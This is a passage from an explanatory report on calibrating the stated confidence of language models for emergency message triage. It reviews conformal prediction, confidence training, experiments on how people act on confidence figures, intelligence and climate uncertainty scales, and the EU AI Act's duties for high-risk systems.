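| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 45% | 52% | 57% |

GPT-5 mini declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. That is useful, but over a third of the answers it did give were wrong, and a plain cut-off did slightly better. Simply telling the models to write "I don't know" when uncertain had much less predictable effects. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of the questions and Llama almost none.

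A prompt can make a model more cautious, but it can't set a precise threshold for answering. The models weren't calculating their expected score. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 left GPT-5 mini's error rate at about 42%. Raising the reward for declining to 40 points reduced it to 29%. At that reward, a system trying to maximise its points would never answer, yet GPT-5 mini still answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right.

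An agency that needs a stated limit on errors can use Shen's method, which takes 200 labelled questions and finds a cut-off for the model's confidence. Above that cut-off, the error rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than the chosen limit. If no cut-off qualifies, every case goes to a person. With a limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had a qualifying cut-off, and with 10% none did. The best model was wrong on about 8% of the science questions, but 16 errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate of about 12%.

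In one of Shen's examples, a model gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence and stated 90% confidence in it. Recalibration lowered the confidence to 69.6%, just below the cut-off of 70.2%, so the system passed the question to a person.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a formula for the minimum share of cases that any method must withhold to reduce a system's error rate from *μ* to *α*. If every error counts equally, the minimum is (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*). A model with 150 errors in 1,000 messages must withhold at least 106 messages to reach a 5% error rate, even if every message it withholds is an error.

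### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the officer a short list of queues that includes the right queue at a guaranteed rate. It works with any model that can score every option.

Suppose staff have labelled 99 messages. For each one, they note the probability that the model gave to the right queue, and the tenth-lowest is 15%. For every new message, the system then lists all queues with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives 70% to "blocked road" and 20% to "people trapped", both appear and someone should read the message. If the model gives 95% to "blocked road", only that queue appears.

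The right queue will be on the list for at least 90% of new messages. To see why, add the new message to the 99 and rank all 100 by the probability given to the right queue. If the new message is just like the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The list omits the right queue only if the message takes one of the lowest ten. In general, for a chosen error rate *α*,

$$\Pr(\text{the right answer is on the list}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

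The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor model will produce long lists, and a list of all five queues saves no work even though it is always right. The 90% is an average, so the rate could be much lower for messages in one language. An officer who wants 99.9% would need at least 999 labelled messages, because with fewer the method has to list every queue.

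The guarantee depends on new cases being "just like the others", a condition statisticians call exchangeability, meaning that the labelled and new cases were equally likely to have come in any order. A new disaster can break this condition at once. If the staff labelled messages from a flood and the next event is a wildfire, the right queue may get low probabilities far more often than before. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that the right answer is missing too often when the new cases come mostly from a harder group. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, found that in the tasks with catastrophic failures, the scores on which the guarantee depends had changed almost completely.

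The guarantee can fail even if the messages stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight models and found that changes such as compressing the model or altering the randomness of its output can be enough. An office that switches to a compressed model on a laptop when the internet fails would need to label cases for that version in advance. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from 90% to 74% when a model was shown other models all giving the same wrong answer. This matters for systems in which several AI agents discuss a case.

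Related methods that limit the error rate have the same weakness. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, the error rate exceeded its limit in 14 of 16 transfers from one dataset to another. A monitor that received the right answer to every case certified none of the 16, which was the safe response. A flood centre seldom gets such complete feedback during a flood.

### Training models to state better confidence

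Developers can also train a model to write better figures in the first place. Two studies from 2026 show how this can go wrong.

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state how often it answers a question correctly. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The training example for a question showed 95% confidence if all ten answers were right and 5% if none were. Cacioli pre-registered the study, publicly filing the plan and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

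In the April 2026 results, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, about the same as chance, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. This happened because the plan limited training to the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Nearly all of these questions had a confidence target of 95%, so the model learned to write 95% every time.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774 on new ones, though accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. A control model trained on randomly shuffled confidence figures stayed at 0.501. This second experiment was exploratory because it wasn't part of the plan. The main model gave almost all its answers a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and was right 22% and 77% of the time respectively. Someone who read all the answers marked 5%, about half the total, would find roughly three-quarters of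 the errors. A reader with time for only a fifth of the answers couldn't tell which of those marked 5% to check first.

In September 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues reported a similar problem in three reasoning models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fewer than 5% of the models' responses had a stated confidence below 50%, although many of the responses were wrong. The researchers then studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from a score for each. The score rewarded right answers and subtracted the squared gap between confidence and outcome, as in the Brier score.

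This should favour honest figures, but a model can learn only from the figures it tries. If it almost always states 95%, it will rarely be rewarded for stating 40% on a hard question, even when 40% would score better. Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that the training signal for each figure is proportional to how often the model uses it. During training, the ECE of Qwen3-8B fell but its AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

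The same method did better in the study's final tests. On maths, it increased average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 and reduced ECE from 0.34 to 0.14, but ECE on other subjects was still 0.31.

One remedy is to show the model a wide range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers collect 50 responses to each question and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the share of responses that were right and that response's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 were right, the target is 70% for a right response and 20% for a wrong one, so the average across all 50 is 40%. They use equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learns from wrong responses when to state low confidence, but isn't rewarded for copying their reasoning. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.09 on maths, the subject used in training,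 but only to 0.18 elsewhere, without a loss of average accuracy.

### What each method requires

The methods differ most in what access they need and in what happens when the cases change.

| Method | Labelled cases | Access | Extra cost | When the cases change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | About 50 to 200 for each model and task | Any confidence figure | Almost none | Can make calibration worse; needs refitting |
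| Claim-level checking | Some, to correct the scores | Text only | About six calls per answer, or more with repeated answers | Fails on false premises unless the verifier has outside evidence |
| Probe and steering | Many questions with known answers, each tried 50 times | The model's activations | Up to 50 extra runs per question | Steering works across subjects; calibration tested only on maths |
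| Reward for declining | None, except for testing | Text only | A longer prompt | Varies by model and by difficulty |
| Conformal prediction | About 100 for 90% coverage, 1,000 for 99.9% | A score for every option | Almost none | The guarantee no longer holds |
| Training | Thousands of questions | The model's weights | Specialised hardware, then almost none | Calibration is worse on new subjects |

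None of the studies behind this table used disaster messages, and most used small models and questions with short answers.

For an agency with a closed model, Platt scaling is a reasonable place to start. The agency can also use the labels required for scaling to check whether the model is less confident when it is wrong. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, and more labels won't help. The agency would do better to pay for repeated answers or claim checks, which can add information that the original confidence score lacks. When a new disaster begins, staff should treat the old correction as provisional and have a person review more of the messages until they have labelled enough new ones to refit it.

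## Experiments on how people use stated confidence

Correcting a model's confidence from 90% to 70% is useful only if the person who reads the figure acts differently. Some of the best evidence that people can use such figures comes from weather research. In three experiments published in 2012, the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had students play the manager of a road maintenance company, who must either pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they ice over. All the students saw a forecast of the overnight low. Some also saw the probability of freezing, and others got advice on whether to salt, much like an official warning.

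Students who saw probabilities salted more often when they should have, and wasted less salt, than those who saw only a temperature. They also trusted the forecast more. When the forecasts became less accurate, students who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act, and the probabilities weakened this effect. Deciding whether to salt has the same structure as deciding whether to evacuate, since precautions can be worthwhile at a low probability. But unlike a duty officer in a flood, the students knew what each mistake would cost and had nothing else to attend to.

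### Words and impressions

Words convey confidence less well than numbers because readers disagree about what the words mean, as Terranova and colleagues found with phrases from LLMs. In a 2009 study, David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. Many readers took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even with the panel's definitions at hand, though printing the numbers beside the words helped.

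If the rule is to evacuate a district when its chance of flooding is above 5%, and a model writes that flooding is "unlikely", an officer who takes the word to mean 3% will wait, while a colleague who takes it to mean 15% will evacuate.

Much LLM output contains neither a number nor a hedge, so readers judge it by the prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read models' answers to test questions, with explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the longer answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the model's actual accuracy and better distinguished right answers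 from wrong ones. However, participants only judged the answers and didn't make any decisions that had consequences.

### Calibration alone

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, studied how people act on a model's predictions. In one experiment, 150 online workers in the United States each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 workers played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the model's probability of repayment, and could then revise their rating. Everyone learned the outcome after each case and rated their trust in the model.

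Each worker saw only one version of the model. Calibration reduced the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But it made no significant difference to the workers' trust, and it did not make their choices follow the model's probabilities more closely.

This is weaker evidence against calibration than it sounds. An average error of nine points is hard to notice in 20 cases. The calibration method also never reverses the order of two forecasts, so a worker who was more likely to cancel at higher probabilities would look much the same with either version. The researchers measured the correlation between choices and probabilities, which can be high even if the choices are poor. For example, someone who cancels only at 40% or above, when 20% would be a better threshold, follows the forecast closely but makes the wrong choice whenever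 it falls between the two.

A further adjustment did raise the correlation. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices, small probabilities feel larger than they are and large ones feel smaller. A common formula for the felt probability is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

Nizri and colleagues took γ = 0.71 from a survey of Americans. At that value, 5% feels like about 11% and 90% like about 79%. They therefore displayed an adjusted figure that should feel like the calibrated probability. In both experiments, participants' choices followed the predictions more closely than with calibration alone.

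The drawback is that the displayed figure is no longer the probability. Under the formula, a calibrated 8% would appear as about 3%, and a calibrated 90% as more than 99%. An agency whose plan calls for evacuation at 5% would see 3% and wait, even though the calibrated probability was 8%. The adjustment might suit people who decide by intuition, but it would be dangerous for anyone who follows a written rule.

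### Confidence and past accuracy

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) found that confidence figures improved decisions. They asked 272 people online to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, with feedback after every answer. Most participants had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
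|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, and they gained fewer than two correct answers out of 40. A participant who accepted every AI prediction would have scored 80%.

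The AI was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers had chosen the cases so that four of these errors had low confidence figures and four had high ones. Compared with participants who saw only the prediction, both groups with case-by-case figures were less likely to follow the low-confidence errors and more likely to follow the high-confidence ones. They were using the figures, so high confidence in a wrong prediction misled them. An agency should expect the same effect if it displays confidence from a model whose figures do not reliably separate correct predictions from errors.

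*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by the same four researchers and a colleague at a medical centre, draws a stronger conclusion from this experiment and makes recommendations for doctors. Its abstract credits the improvement to showing people the AI's accuracy on similar past cases, and calls this especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the experiment, the group that saw confidence scored one point higher than the group that saw similar-case accuracy, a difference well within chance. People who saw similar-case accuracy followed confident errors slightly less often, but that difference wasn't significant either. The experiment supports giving people some figure for each case, but doesn't show which kind is better. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, a very different task from making medical decisions.

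Similar-case accuracy is practical because an agency can calculate it from its own labelled messages, even if the model supplies no usable confidence. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose a related approach, which is to tell people how an AI performs on particular subgroups. A duty officer's screen could show, for example, that the model correctly sorts 95% of posts in one language and 60% in another.

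### Probabilities or explanations

Chatbots are more likely to offer an explanation than a probability. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two among science and engineering students. In one study, 100 students each had to infer the missing panel of a pattern in ten visual puzzles. Those with AI support saw six correct predictions and four wrong ones.

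Each group of 20 students had 80 chances to recover from an AI error by rejecting the AI's answer and finding the right one. Students who saw probabilities for all the options recovered 30 times (37.5%), and students who saw an explanation written by an LLM recovered 13 times (16.2%). However, the differences in recovery across the four kinds of AI support were not statistically significant (p = .055). The probabilities and the explanations also came from different models, so the two groups may not have been correcting the same kinds of mistake. Overall accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no kind of support was significantly better than the AI's prediction alone.

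The order reversed when 80 other students answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), again with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| Support | Followed correct predictions | Recovered from errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
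| Explanation by an LLM | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students with LLM explanations did better than the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues note that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on these questions, so the probabilities were of little use as a warning. Readers can also check a written argument about a logic problem line by line, which is much harder with a verbal account of a visual pattern.

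If that is the reason, explanations should help a duty officer only when the officer can check them quickly. The officer can compare "Medical queue, because the caller mentions insulin" with the message in a few seconds, but has no quick way to check an explanation of why a river will probably flood by midnight, even if it is just as fluent. In a smaller study with 27 students and the same type of visual puzzle, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the students saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same when they then saw an explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

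The students could also have made better use of the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues tried a simple rule that replaced a student's answer to a puzzle with the AI's prediction only if the AI's top probability was far enough above its second highest. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. They devised the rule after the experiment and tested it on the same answers, so the gain on new puzzles could be smaller.

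### Saying "I don't know"

In an emergency, it is sometimes best to admit ignorance and call someone who can look. Access to AI seems to make people much less willing to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five online experiments with 3,132 people. Each person got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the model so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong.

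In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When they were not paid for accuracy, access to AI raised their average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped somewhat. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% sure. In one of these experiments, which reminded participants of the payments at every question, people with access to AI declined 8% of the questions and got 16% right and 76% wrong, losing an average of six cents per question. People without AI declined 41%, got 27% right and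 lost about half a cent per question. The payments made people consult the AI less often, but when its advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, the share of declined questions still fell from 39% to 7%.

The size of the harm is artificial, because people who usually get good answers from AI have some reason to follow it, and nobody warned these participants that the questions were traps. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would be as unwilling to decline to answer if the advice were usually right. They also didn't vary the confidence of the advice. A follow-up could print "15% confident" beside the colour of the turtle and measure how many people go back to saying that they don't know.

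Other research suggests that people may respond to stated confidence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) found that people given national security scenarios switched their answer more often when the researchers described the decision aid in highly confident terms. The description had less effect on people with little trust in AI.

High confidence doesn't always persuade people, however. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether others were being truthful after seeing an AI's verdict. When the AI's accuracy was low, their ratings differed from its verdict by an average of 6 points for indecisive verdicts of "deceptive" and 40 points for very confident ones. For very confident verdicts of "truthful", the gap was 23 points. Part of the increase with confidence is arithmetic, because an extreme verdict leaves more room for disagreement.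 Someone who ignored the AI and always answered near the middle of the scale would produce a similar rise. The larger gap for confident verdicts of "deceptive" than for confident verdicts of "truthful" might just reflect a general tendency to believe people. That tendency could also matter in a flood centre if an LLM marks a caller's report as a probable hoax.

### Learning a model's habits

People can learn how reliable a particular model's stated confidence is if they find out quickly when the model is wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people online a display of moving coloured dots for one second, then told them which colour an AI considered more numerous and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right 50 times, with immediate feedback. The display actually had equal numbers of dots in each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only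 useful clue. The AI was right half the time.

| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with the overconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. Li and Steyvers describe what they learned with a formula that converts the stated confidence *c* into the accuracy *v* that a person expects:

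$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is their sensitivity to its confidence. This is the same curve as Platt scaling, except that the person fits it in their head. After each round, both numbers shift in proportion to the person's surprise at the outcome. In the overconfident group, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and *w* rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. When the AI stated 60% confidence, people expected it to be right about 70% of the time at the start, but only about a third of the time by the end.

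Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of people in the reversed-confidence group were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

The confidence figures in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. The stated confidence of real models is often far less informative, as Han and colleagues found with ultrasound cases, and users can't make up for that with practice. An agency therefore can't skip recalibration and rely on its staff to learn to correct a miscalibrated model.

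Participants also got immediate and complete feedback, which a duty officer seldom gets. Staff could get such feedback by practicing on old messages with known outcomes, but they would need to repeat the practice whenever the agency changed models.

### The case for exaggerated confidence

If people misread accurate confidence figures, a designer could try to improve their decisions by displaying deliberately inaccurate ones. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that this can work. They used four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, and a person's income level from census data. People answered each question on a sliding scale, saw the advice, and could then change their answer.

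The researchers first collected thousands of these responses. People changed their answer after only about half of the advice. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a person would change their answer and by how much, then used it to choose the displayed confidence that should lead to the best final answers. They calculated the displayed confidence with the Platt scaling formula, but required both of its adjustable numbers to be zero or greater. With both set to 1, confidence just above 50% would be displayed as 73%, and 80% would be displayed as 92%.

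They then recruited 50 new people for each task and randomly showed them either the original figures or the altered ones. Accuracy improved more with the altered figures on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks in Britain, final accuracy with the altered figures was 8.5 percentage points higher on the paintings task and 1.7 points higher on the cities task. The combined improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

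The main reason is probably that the advice was more accurate than the people. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, while people alone were right 64% to 73% of the time. The advice was an average of earlier participants' answers, used as a stand-in for an AI. Suppose a person and an adviser disagree on 100 yes/no questions, and the adviser is right on 75 of them. Someone who follows the advice at random half the time gets 50 right. If a more confident display makes them follow it 60% of the time, they get 55 right. But if the adviser is right on only 25 of the disagreements, the same increase lowers their score from 50 to 45. In the experiment, the gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate. If a model is good at floods but poor at wildfires, exaggerating its confidence would therefore make people's answers about wildfires worse, even if it had improved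 their answers about floods.

Vodrahalli and colleagues do not recommend the method for practical use, and they acknowledge that their altered advice can mislead people. They aimed to show that designers should consider how people respond to a system, and the experiment supports that. They compare the altered figures to a nudge that helps people take account of a number they would otherwise underweight.

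The objection from honesty is serious for a public agency, because an official who has to answer for a decision needs to know what the evidence was, and the designer would have deliberately overstated it. The false figure would also affect other decisions that depend on it. Of the 800 messages that the duty officer leaves unread, 98.75% are in the right queue. With both of the formula's numbers set to 1, that share would appear to be about 99.5%, so the officer would expect four errors instead of ten and might stop reading too soon.

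Exaggeration may also stop working. Participants in the dot experiment learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 rounds, and people who got feedback on exaggerated advice would presumably do the same. They might then keep discounting the figures after the agency switched to an honest system. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and didn't study how people adapt over time, so their experiment can't show how long the benefit would last.

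An agency could encourage staff to follow good advice honestly, for example by showing them how often they and the model were right in past disagreements. If that worked as well as exaggerating the model's confidence, there would be little reason to exaggerate, but Vodrahalli and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

### When the person and the model disagree

The theorem about human alignment proves that even calibrated confidence can combine badly with a person's own judgement. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* tested this with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, then guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They were then shown an AI's probability that the card was red and could guess again.

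About 100 people played each version. The AI was calibrated by design in all of them, but the researchers varied which cards players saw. In the least aligned version, the game tended to show too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's figure implied, and too many when it had less. The cards therefore misled players when a fair sample could have helped them correct the AI. Another version showed a fair sample, and a third biased the sample in the opposite direction, so that it could help players correct the AI.

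Players who started with the worse guess switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two well-aligned versions. Yet ECE was lowest in the least aligned version, at 0.036, compared with 0.055 for the fair sample and 0.090 for the helpful bias. A buyer who chose on calibration alone would have picked the version that helped these players least. Players in different versions saw different evidence, though, so alignment may not explain the whole difference.

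The researchers also tried to repair the least aligned version by recalibrating the AI separately for each level of the player's confidence, using data from another 302 people. This improved the final guesses by only about two percentage points, although the researchers think a finer adjustment could do better.

People also most need a good confidence signal when they disagree with a model, and real models may not provide one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built on LLMs such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw guesses from two AI teammates with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave its final answer. When the humans and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to decide who was right would have worked little better than chance.

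The teams still did better than either the humans or the AI alone. They failed to use correct AI suggestions in 3.9% of cases and gave up a correct answer because of the AI's advice in 1.7%. A common problem was false confirmation, in which a team's first answer was wrong and one AI teammate agreed with it. In those cases, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

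On other questions, the AI agents could answer on their own, and a wrong answer could make the team lose points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, and one team did so after an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Eight of the nine teams gained points from muting, mostly by watching how often the agents had recently been right. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than they should have, after the team might already have lost points because of the agent. In a dispatch room, waiting to see an agent fail would do much more harm.

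### Distance from real emergencies

The trivia players faced rivals and time pressure, so their task resembled an emergency more than most of the other tasks did. The table shows the consequences of a single mistake for participants in these experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Cost of one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nizri and colleagues, loans | 175 online workers | Up to 10 cents |
| Behzad and colleagues | 272 people online | About 10 cents of a bonus |
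| Cohen and colleagues | 207 students | 10 shekels not earned |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 3,132 people online | Nothing or 10 cents |
| Li and Steyvers | 200 people online | 1 cent not earned |
| *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* | 401 people online | 12 pence |
| Gor and colleagues | 23 trivia players | Points in a tournament |

Higher stakes could make people more careful, as the payments did in the film experiments. They could also come with fatigue, noise and many demands at once, which would make people less likely to read probabilities carefully. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

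Evidence from professionals is scarcer and mostly concerns access to AI rather than its stated confidence. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) reviews two randomised trials in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. In a trial of diagnosis with 50 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored two points higher on reasoning after adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from four points lower to eight points higher. In a trial of treatment decisions with 92 doctors, GPT-4 improved scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. That delay might be acceptable in a clinic, but not to an officer who has 200 messages to check before the last boat leaves.

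Expertise does not reliably protect people from bad advice either. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers who have studied safety-critical work since 2020 report that wrong AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse. A confidence figure might reduce that harm if it were low when the prediction was wrong. None of the experiments described here tested this with emergency staff under time pressure.

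## Existing rules and guidance

Agencies have no proven design for displaying confidence, but they must still follow any rules that apply to them. To address unreliable confidence, a rule could require that a system show its confidence, that someone check the calibration, that the system be tested on the agency's own cases, or that users learn to interpret the output. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have had rules on stating uncertainty for years, but most rules on AI concern accuracy and human oversight.

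### Professions that already state uncertainty

The US intelligence agencies adopted a common standard after the failure of their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate contained unexplained statements of confidence. That estimate and the 9/11 attacks led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring evaluators to check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty. The common standard, a directive known as ICD 203, followed in 2007. Its present form is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The agencies' website, *IC Analytic Standards*, gives June 2023 as the date of the latest approval.

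Analysts must describe the likelihood of an event with one of seven terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave its authors a similar scale with different ranges in a 2010 guidance note. The table shows each scale's term for the same probability, using the narrowest of the IPCC's seven main terms that applies.

| Probability | ICD 203 | IPCC |
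|---|---|---|
| 2% | Almost no chance (1–5%) | Very unlikely (0–10%) |
| 8% | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Very unlikely (0–10%) |
| 40% | Unlikely (20–45%) | About as likely as not (33–66%) |
| 60% | Likely (55–80%) | About as likely as not (33–66%) |
| 85% | Very likely (80–95%) | Likely (66–100%) |

The intelligence scale works better for an agency that evacuates when the chance of a flood is above 5%, because it happens to have a boundary at 5%, while the IPCC's main terms don't separate 2% from 8%. Neither scale would help an officer who should read any message with more than a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, because neither makes distinctions below 1%. An LLM was presumably trained on both kinds of report and could use "likely" in either sense, so an agency that displays an LLM's probability terms should state which scale they come from.

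Intelligence analysts also use "confidence" differently from researchers who study LLMs. For an analyst, likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence is how strong the basis for the judgement is, given factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources. A forecaster might give a district a 60% chance of flooding but have low confidence in that figure because the upstream gauge has failed. ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since "we have low confidence that flooding is likely" sounds like a prediction that the district will stay dry. Some LLM systems, such as the one that rates earthquake posts for plausibility, also produce separate figures for likelihood and confidence.

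Several other parts of the directive would suit an LLM's output. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and, where appropriate, name developments that would change their judgement. They must also not avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. This last rule would usefully limit abstention, because a model that declined to judge any ambiguous message would make very few errors but leave the officer with most of the work.

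ICD 203 requires each agency to review its reports against the standards and train its analysts every year, but it does not require anyone to measure calibration, for example by counting how often events that analysts called "likely" happened. An analyst could follow every rule on wording and still be badly overconfident.

The IPCC has a better reason for not measuring calibration, since nobody can yet check a projection for 2100. Its authors rate their confidence on five levels, based on the evidence and how far it agrees, and keep a traceable account of how they reached each rating. Weather services can check their forecasts within days, and emergency staff could check an LLM's sorting of messages about as quickly. In guidelines from 2008, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) encouraged weather services to tell users how uncertain a forecast is, in a form that suits the audience.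 Centres that run global ensemble forecasts also exchange reliability tables, which contain the counts used to draw a reliability diagram, under the WMO's verification scheme.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency calls, dispatch and the triage of emergency patients, as the text in *AI Act Documents* shows. The Act allows such systems under conditions and does not ban them, according to the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*.

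The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, with examples that it does not regard as exhaustive. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by a German law firm, dates the draft to 19 May 2026 and notes that it is not binding. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists these examples, among others:

| What the system does | How the Commission classes it |
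|---|---|
| Sorts calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker spot signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to send crews | High-risk |
| Interprets flood or wildfire data in advance to help commanders position equipment, with human confirmation | Exempt, as a preparatory task |
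| Transcribes poor-quality emergency calls and picks out keywords | Outside this category |
| Scans social media for trending topics that may indicate a disaster | Outside this category |

Software like Seattle's, which prompts a dispatcher during a call, would probably be high-risk. The classification depends on what a system is for, not on how easily someone could catch its errors. Transcription is outside the category, even though a transcript that changes 14 Mill Lane to 41 Mill Lane sends the boat to the wrong house. If two products give a district the same 8% chance of flooding, only the one that also recommends where to send crews would be high-risk.

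Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that under the draft guidelines human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by having an officer approve each recommendation. An agency that turns a general chatbot into a call-sorting system may also take on the duties of a provider, because Article 25 can impose them on anyone who gives an existing system a high-risk purpose.

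The European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 15* contain the EU AI Act's most important duties for confidence. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no number. The instructions must state that level, the metrics behind it and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for specific groups of people, which could include speakers of different languages. People overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it.

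None of these articles mentions confidence or calibration. A vendor could declare that its system sorts 90% of calls correctly, warn against over-reliance and provide a stop button, without showing which calls are doubtful. This may change if the screen does show confidence, because instructions must be correct and complete and, where applicable, help users interpret the output. A vendor that knew its "95%" answers were right only 80% of the time would struggle to justify omitting that from the instructions. Nobody has tested this reading, because the articles do not apply yet.

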